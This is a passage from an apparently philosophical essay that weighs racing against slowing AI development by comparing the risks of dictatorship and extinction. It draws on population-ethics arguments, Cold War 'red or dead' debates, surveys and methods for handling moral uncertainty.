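We can turn these prices into a rough R, although Adsera and colleagues don't do so. As in the calculations on AI and economic growth, we assume that a year of life is worth six years of consumption and that every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. For someone on average pay, tripling or quadrupling their income is then worth between 18% and 23% of a year of life. Living without elections would therefore lower an American's quality of life to about 0.8, the same as the baseline number. For a Chinese respondent, the result is about 0.95. The loss of elections alone would justify racing only if people demanded about 20 times their present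 income in exchange.

These estimates are probably too low for A, because the experiment covered only elections, and the imaginary societies without them had no secret police, censorship or camps. The American price is also partly an extrapolation, since no society in the experiment offered an income above about 2.8 times the national average. People who have never voted in a free election may underestimate its value, though Americans may also overestimate how much worse life would be without free elections.

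The belief that democracy matters more than anything else seems to be much less common worldwide than in the West. In an earlier experiment in Brazil, France and the United States, Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) found that democratic institutions outweighed every other consideration for an overwhelming majority. In the newer study, elections were the best predictor of people's choices only in Argentina and the United States. The best predictor was safety in Singapore and the respondent's own income in the other five countries. Even Argentinians chose a society without elections slightly more often than not if it offered them close to the average income or better, public healthcare and reasonably safe streets.

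Adsera and colleagues also find that richer people ask for more money to give up elections. This is because extra money is worth less to them, not because they value elections more. If AI made everyone ten times richer in both F and A, people would have more to lose by dying, but elections would be worth the same to them. An American's loss from giving up elections would fall from 18% of the value of a year to about 13%, so R would fall too.

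### Communist rule or nuclear war

During the Cold War, people in the West argued about whether it was better to be "red or dead". In the 1950s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that nuclear disarmament would probably lead to communist domination, but that this was better than nuclear war. Christianity Today (1958) attacked this view as "an all-time low for moral expediency" because it made staying alive the highest good, and said people were no longer willing to be martyrs.

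McMahan's answer to a similar argument applies here. Many people would risk their own lives to defend their country, but it doesn't follow that all of them should be willing to risk everyone's life. A soldier who dies for freedom usually expects someone to survive and enjoy it. Martyrs also choose to die, unlike most of the people who would die in a nuclear war.

The philosopher Sidney Hook, who debated Russell in print in 1958, thought free countries should be ready to fight, since showing that they would rather surrender than risk war would give their enemies every reason to threaten one. Countries that stood firm might never have to choose between surrender and war. The diplomat George Kennan, who had shaped America's early policy towards the Soviet Union, later sided with Russell and told the *New York Times Magazine* that it was better to be red than dead. *Civil Defense*, an article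 written in reply, objected that the choice was false because the United States had so far stayed free and avoided nuclear war.

That is a good reason not to treat domination and war as the only possible outcomes, and supporters of racing can say the same about dictatorship and extinction. But someone who hopes for F still has to decide how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other.

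In the 1980s, philosophers started to compare the risks more explicitly. Douglas Lackey weighed the expected harm of each policy and favoured giving up nuclear weapons, mainly because a two-sided nuclear war would kill far more people than anything likely to happen to a disarmed country. Gregory Kavka thought nobody could estimate the chances and harms well enough to do this. For such cases he proposed the *Disaster Avoidance Principle*, under which we should choose the policy with the lowest total chance of disaster. He thought this favoured keeping the weapons, even though they made nuclear war, the worse disaster, more likely.

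In the standard gamble, the total chance of disaster is 50% with slowing and 40% with racing, so Kavka's principle favours racing. The principle gives the same results as setting R to 1, because it treats dictatorship and extinction equally once both qualify as disasters.

McMahan replied that the principle needs more information than Kavka assumed was available. We might be sure that war is less likely under deterrence than domination is under disarmament. But each policy carries some risk of both disasters, and we can't tell which policy has the lower total risk without knowing roughly how large each risk is. Likewise, someone today who knows only that racing makes extinction more likely and dictatorship less likely can't say which policy is more likely to avoid both. And if they know enough to compare the totals, they probably also know enough to ask whether dictatorship is as bad as extinction.

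### What the polls show

Opinion polls that people cite as evidence that the public would rather die than live under communism may show only a preference for fighting a war that America might win, which is very different from preferring that everyone die. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit about Cold War civil defence, says that 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism in a poll during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The exhibit doesn't name the pollster or quote the question, so it's unclear which preference the poll measured.

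British answers during the Berlin crisis were quite different. Time reported a Gallup poll that asked people whether they would rather be red than dead. Of those questioned, 31% chose red, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. Refusing was reasonable, since Time itself called the question loaded. Only one person in eight thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war.

Britons and Americans may have disagreed more about war than about communism. Only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. Americans were also pessimistic, but less so. A few months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, 52% told Gallup their own chances were poor, 37% said fifty-fifty and 5% said very good.

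Suppose someone thinks they have an even chance of surviving the war and that life afterwards would be as good as before. On average, war would then take away half of their remaining life. If they prefer war to communist rule, they must put the quality of life under communism below 0.5, but they needn't think it is worse than death. If they put their chance of survival at 20%, they must put that quality below 0.2. Taken literally, the American poll suggests that most people's R was above 0.5.

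However, many Americans had a distorted idea of what they were rejecting. Smith (1994), in *That Knock at the Door*, describes how American newspapers, films and politicians between 1947 and 1953 presented terror and slavery as part of everyday Soviet life. Smith argues that this exaggerated real horrors because Americans were projecting fears about their own society onto the Soviet Union. People who imagine that everyone under communism lives in a camp will prefer almost anything else. Telling a pollster "I would fight" also commits them to nothing, so it may express loyalty more than a considered judgment. *The Shadow Of Death*, a book chapter on American attitudes around the time of the Cuban crisis, reports that many people saw nuclear war as an acceptable risk in a noble cause.

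McMahan wrote in 1986 that most scientists thought nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone. A person could therefore prefer war to communist rule while expecting that humanity would survive, perhaps in freedom. McMahan thought the survivors would not be free, because any government that emerged from the ruins would have to be authoritarian. If he was right, many of those who chose war in the polls had misjudged what it would bring. Either way, their answers are poor evidence that people would accept extinction to avoid dictatorship.

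### How people judge extinction

In more recent experiments, Schubert and colleagues asked about extinction directly. They first surveyed 183 Americans, and 78% said that human extinction would be bad. Asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, participants answered 4.45 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

The researchers then asked larger groups to make Parfit's comparison, with 80% of humanity dying instead of 99%. Among people who ranked the outcome with no catastrophe first and extinction last, the table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they saw a bigger difference between 80% and 100% dying than between nobody and 80% dying. Other groups saw altered versions of the question.

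| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| The victims become infertile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survival leads to a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

In the original version, most people seem to have focused on the deaths, as someone with the present-only view would. But the share who found extinction uniquely bad roughly doubled when the researchers reminded people that survivors could have a long future. This suggests that many had overlooked later generations rather than decided they don't matter.

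The last row is more directly relevant to the comparison with A. People find extinction worse if it prevents a wonderful future. They would presumably find it less bad if it prevented a dreadful one, so describing permanent tyranny might have lowered these percentages. Schubert and colleagues didn't test that, but in their first study, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction was worse.

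*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five newer studies, with 2,147 people in the United States and China, on how much priority preventing extinction should have. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but people thought it would have to be around 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. Someone who considered extinction thousands of times worse than any other disaster would prioritize preventing it at a far lower probability. Giving people reasons to rank it higher had little effect, although in the earlier experiments a short reminder about the future changed how many people found extinction uniquely bad.

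## How much weight these moral views deserve

On the baseline numbers, the total view and the present-only view both favour slowing in the standard gamble, while the wide, hard view favours racing. Someone who accepts those numbers still has to decide how much to trust each view. Philosophers have argued about which view is right for half a century, and few people who study the arguments end up certain.

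### The case for person-affecting views

Thornley rejects person-affecting views but explains their appeal fairly. One attraction is the idea that welfare matters because it matters to someone. If an outcome can be better without being better for anyone, people start to look like "mere containers of value".

These views are also attractive because they demand less. Suppose everyone alive could trade their wonderful life for one barely worth living, and that this would raise the chance that humanity lasts a billion years instead of dying out within a century. If the longer future would hold 10¹⁷ wonderful lives, the total view requires the sacrifice even if it raises that chance by only 8 in 100 million. (Thornley's paper gives 8 in 10 million, which looks like a decimal error.) Hard views forbid the sacrifice, and soft views at most permit it.

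However, we can refuse such sacrifices without denying that future lives have value. A hospital may not take your kidney by force, and nobody concludes that the lives of people with kidney failure are worthless. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell uses this comparison to show that valuing future people doesn't create a duty to have children. In the standard gamble, slowing is also better for people alive today, so the worry hardly arises.

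These views can also require too little of us. Suppose everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless you endure the small pain of scratching your finger. As far as welfare goes, hard views forbid you to scratch it and soft views let you refuse, however many wonderful lives depend on it. A defender can reasonably reply that humanity is worth preserving for other reasons, such as Frick's, but then a person-affecting view is at best part of the truth about extinction.

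### The fission argument

Thornley also argues that person-affecting views don't really demand less. The argument uses a thought experiment from Parfit, in which surgeons could divide Anna's brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body. The two people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, would both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness would continue in each.

| | No operation | Operation |
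|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 70 (before the split) |
| Lefty | – | 100 |
| Righty | – | 100 |

A person-affecting view has to say whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, like children whom nobody has to create.

If they are, a hard view forbids the operation, because Anna is the only person who exists either way and she drops from 80 to 70. But the operation seems good for Anna, the person the view is meant to protect. If the right half of her brain had been destroyed and only Lefty had woken up, Anna would have got everything that matters in survival, followed by a wonderful life. Parfit asked how a double success could be a failure.

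Suppose instead that Lefty and Righty count in full, and that surgeons could split everyone alive into a thousand people at the start of their lives. Each person would have a wonderful life at level 100 if not split, while each of the thousand would have a life at level 1, barely worth living. If welfare adds up and we must do what is best, the view requires the operation, because the thousand lives total 1,000, which is more than 100. If humans reproduced by dividing, like amoebae, everyone in the distant future would be a continuation of somebody alive now. The view would then demand the same huge sacrifices as the total view does for a tiny chance of a long future.

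Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight doesn't help. Suppose Anna gets 80 without the operation, while with it she gets 10 and the other two get 60 each. At half weight, the operation totals 70, so on this view, not operating is better. But 10 for Anna followed by 90 for Lefty alone would be better for her than 80. Adding Righty at 10 shouldn't make her worse off, and changing 90 and 10 to 60 and 60 is an improvement. So the half-weight view also forbids an operation that is good for Anna.

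A defender's best reply is to count Lefty and Righty in full and deny that the results are so bad. Someone who splits gets more life, much as someone who lives to 1,000 does, whereas a stranger born in 2500 doesn't continue anyone's life. Thornley answers that this is little comfort to people who must give up nearly everything for a small chance of that gain, but admits he has no further argument about that case. He has a better answer about the thousand-way split, where each drab life continues the life of someone who could have had a wonderful one. That seems worse than adding drab strangers.

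A defender could also deny that welfare simply adds up, but supporters of the total view could make the same change and avoid the same problems.

The fission argument is good evidence that an aversion to large sacrifices supports person-affecting views less than it seems to. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that value must be value for someone, because in every version of the case the extra life is good for a person who already exists.

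### Comparing three outcomes

A different problem appears when we compare more than two outcomes. Broome pointed out that "neutral" can't mean "equally good". If it did, Afryea living alone at level 5 would be as good as Afryea and Beom-seok both living at 5, and also as good as Afryea living at 5 and Beom-seok at 6. The two outcomes that include Beom-seok would then be equally good, although the second is better for him and worse for nobody.

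So defenders say that adding a good life makes an outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. As we saw earlier, a new good life can then cancel out something bad. Here it cancels out a loss to Afryea:

| | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 5 | – |
| Outcome 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Outcome 3 | 4 | 4 |

Outcome 3 is better than outcome 2, since it is more equal and contains more welfare. Outcome 2 is no worse than outcome 1. So outcome 3 can't be worse than outcome 1.

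Frick replies that the ranking depends on which outcomes are available. When all three are available, giving Beom-seok only 1 is unjust, and this makes outcome 2 worse than outcome 1. Mogensen objects that outcomes can also come about without anyone choosing them. In that case nobody would have treated Beom-seok unjustly, so the puzzle would remain.

Racing is a choice, so someone deciding whether to race can use Frick's reply. Its practical drawback is that governments have many options, so two advisers with the same values and forecasts could disagree about racing just because one of them had thought of a third policy.

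### Giving new lives some weight

On Chappell's hybrid view, we have strong reasons to help people who already exist and weaker reasons to create good lives. Chappell notes that if you see a child drowning, resolving to have another child is no substitute for a rescue, but also finds it bleak to think that a future utopia is no better than a barren rock. Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019), in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, attribute a similar view to McMahan, on which benefits to particular people count for more, but a large enough benefit that isn't to anyone in particular can outweigh them.

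The difficulty is that the weaker reasons don't stay weak when there are so many future people. Take the earlier regime that gives people alive now a quality of life of 0.4 for 40 years, after which humanity recovers fully. Let 10¹⁴ later people live 80 years each, and let each year of their lives count for a fraction *h* of a year for someone alive today. Then

R = 0.6/(1 + 25,000*h*).

| Weight of later people (*h*) | R | Better policy |
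|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | Racing |
| 1 in 125,000 | 0.50 | Either |
| 1 in 25,000 | 0.30 | Slowing |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | Slowing |

People who say they give future people "some weight" presumably mean more than one part in 125,000. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, the break-even weight is ten billion times smaller still. A hybrid view can stay close to the present-only view only if the total weight it gives future people doesn't grow in proportion to their number. For example, it could treat humanity's survival as one large good, worth perhaps as much as the lives of everyone now alive.

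Another kind of hybrid starts from the wide, hard view, which counts improvements to later lives in full, and also gives some weight to creating more lives. In the standard gamble, racing gains 240 trillion years through better lives and loses 720 trillion because fewer people live. So racing is better only if creating a good life counts for less than a third as much as an equal improvement to other people's lives.

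### What the public thinks

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, report that moral philosophers generally find it intuitive that creating happy people is neutral, but most other people don't seem to. In one of their experiments, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, and rated how much better or worse one more person would make it. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08. The gain was about as large as the loss, which conflicts with both the Asymmetry and neutrality. The paper also describes an earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, which asked what matters when a couple decides whether to have a child. Nearly 75% of people thought both the child's happiness and suffering would be relevant,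 and only 15% thought just the suffering would.

These answers don't support the total view. In a study by Caviola and colleagues, people choosing between two happy civilisations preferred one with 10,000 inhabitants to one with 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. They also judged it better to add suffering people to an even more miserable world if this raised average welfare, although reflection strengthened their preference for the better total welfare. The wide, hard view is mistaken in a similar way, because it implies that we should use a device that kills everyone in order to raise the average quality of later lives.

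*Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering, cites a survey that asked people whether they would press a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy inhabitants for every unhappy one. The wording of the question evidently has a large effect on people's answers.

Doolabh and colleagues surveyed 763 readers of the online magazine *Aeon* about the non-identity problem. Readers chose between two ways to prevent the Zika virus from causing brain damage in babies. Mosquito repellent would protect children who were going to be born anyway, while contraception would let women delay pregnancy and have different children. After reading an explanation of the non-identity problem, 135 people mentioned it in their comments. Of these, 86% said it made no difference to their choice,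 4% said it made some difference and 10% said it was decisive.

Most respondents also thought that using up the world's resources would be wrong and would harm future generations, even though doing so would change who was born. That counts against narrow views, which compare people only with themselves. But half of the respondents had graduate degrees and nearly half had studied philosophy at university, so they are hardly typical. Many also misunderstood the Zika question and thought that one method would work better than the other.

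Surveys like these are weak evidence about which view is true, but better evidence against the claim that common sense supports person-affecting views.

### Adding up across views

Newberry and Ord (2021) explain in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* why it works badly for someone who remains unsure to follow the view they find most likely: the answer depends on how finely we divide the views. A person who is 70% confident in person-affecting views, spread evenly over seven versions, and 30% confident in the total view would have to follow the total view.

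In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. For each policy, we multiply its value on each moral view by our *credence* in that view, meaning how likely we think it is to be true, and add up the results. Choosing the policy with the highest total is called *maximising expected moral value*.

The method needs a common scale for different moral views, but the views don't provide one. In an example from Greaves and Ord, one population has 4 people at welfare level 50 and another has 16 people at level 25. The average view ranks the first higher by 25 units, and the total view ranks the second higher by 200. If we give the two views equal credence, the second population ranks higher overall. But the average view doesn't specify how large its units are relative to the total view's, and if we multiplied its values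 by a million, the first would rank higher.

The total view and the present-only view are easier to compare, because they seem to agree about what welfare is worth and disagree only about whose welfare counts. We can therefore say that a year of good life for someone alive today has the same value on both. Extending that scale to the wide, hard view gives the following stakes in the standard gamble:

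| View | Effect of racing, in quality-adjusted years |
|---|---|
| Total | −4.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Wide, hard | +2.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Present-only | −1.9 × 10¹⁰ |

Twice as much is at stake on the total view as on the wide view, so racing is the better choice only if credence in the wide view is more than twice credence in the total view. If those are the only two views, credence in the wide view must be more than two-thirds. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident in the wide, hard view, given the reckless policies it supports.

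The one-third is the same number as in the second hybrid view because, as Mogensen notes, someone who maximises expected moral value mostly behaves as if they were certain of a mixed view. Likewise, someone who divides their credence between the present-only view and the total view needs a credence of only 1 in 125,000 in the total view to favour slowing in the case of the harsh but temporary regime. Greaves and Ord prove more generally that, as the number of possible future people grows, the total view or a close relative overpowers many of its rivals, even at very low credence.

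It doesn't overpower the wide, hard view, because that view's stakes grow just as fast. Strictly speaking, their analysis doesn't cover the wide, hard view, because it excludes theories whose rankings can be cyclical. The sum above treats the strength of that view's case for racing as if it were an amount of value.

The present-only view barely affects the sum, because its stakes are 25,000 times smaller than the total view's. Suppose someone has 98% credence in the present-only view, 1.5% in the wide, hard view and 0.5% in the total view. They are 98.5% sure that slowing is better, yet the sum favors racing. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who see such results as a reason to reject the method.

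One response is to rescale the views so that they have equal influence. Mogensen describes a method that gives every view the same spread of values over the available options. In a choice between two policies, the difference in value between them is then equally large on every view, so the policy with more than half of the credence behind it wins. This protects the present-only view, but it overcorrects, because a view on which slowing is only slightly better than racing would count as much as one on which racing is a catastrophe.

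### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that the moral views send delegates to a parliament, though he offered this only as a metaphor that seems roughly right. In Newberry and Ord's version, each view gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If racing got 40% of the votes, it would have a 40% chance of winning. The lottery is meant to prevent a bare majority from always getting its way.

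The table compares the methods, before any bargaining.

| Credence in total / wide, hard / present-only | Adding up years | Equal say | Racing's chance in the parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | Slowing | Slowing | 33% |
| 20% / 45% / 35% | Racing | Slowing | 45% |
| 40% / 60% / 0% | Slowing | Racing | 60% |
| 0.5% / 1.5% / 98% | Racing | Slowing | 1.5% |

The parliament gives the present-only view real influence, but few people would want to settle a question like this by lottery, and bargaining can avoid that. Suppose another policy would lower the chance of A from 50% to 40% without adding any risk of extinction. Delegates for the total view and the present-only view prefer it even to a certain win for slowing. Delegates for the wide, hard view would still rather race, because the average quality of later lives would be 0.93 with racing and 0.92 with the new policy. But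 if they hold a third of the seats, they can expect an average of only 0.91 from the lottery, so they should accept the compromise. The lottery would be better for them only if they held more than about five-eighths of the seats.
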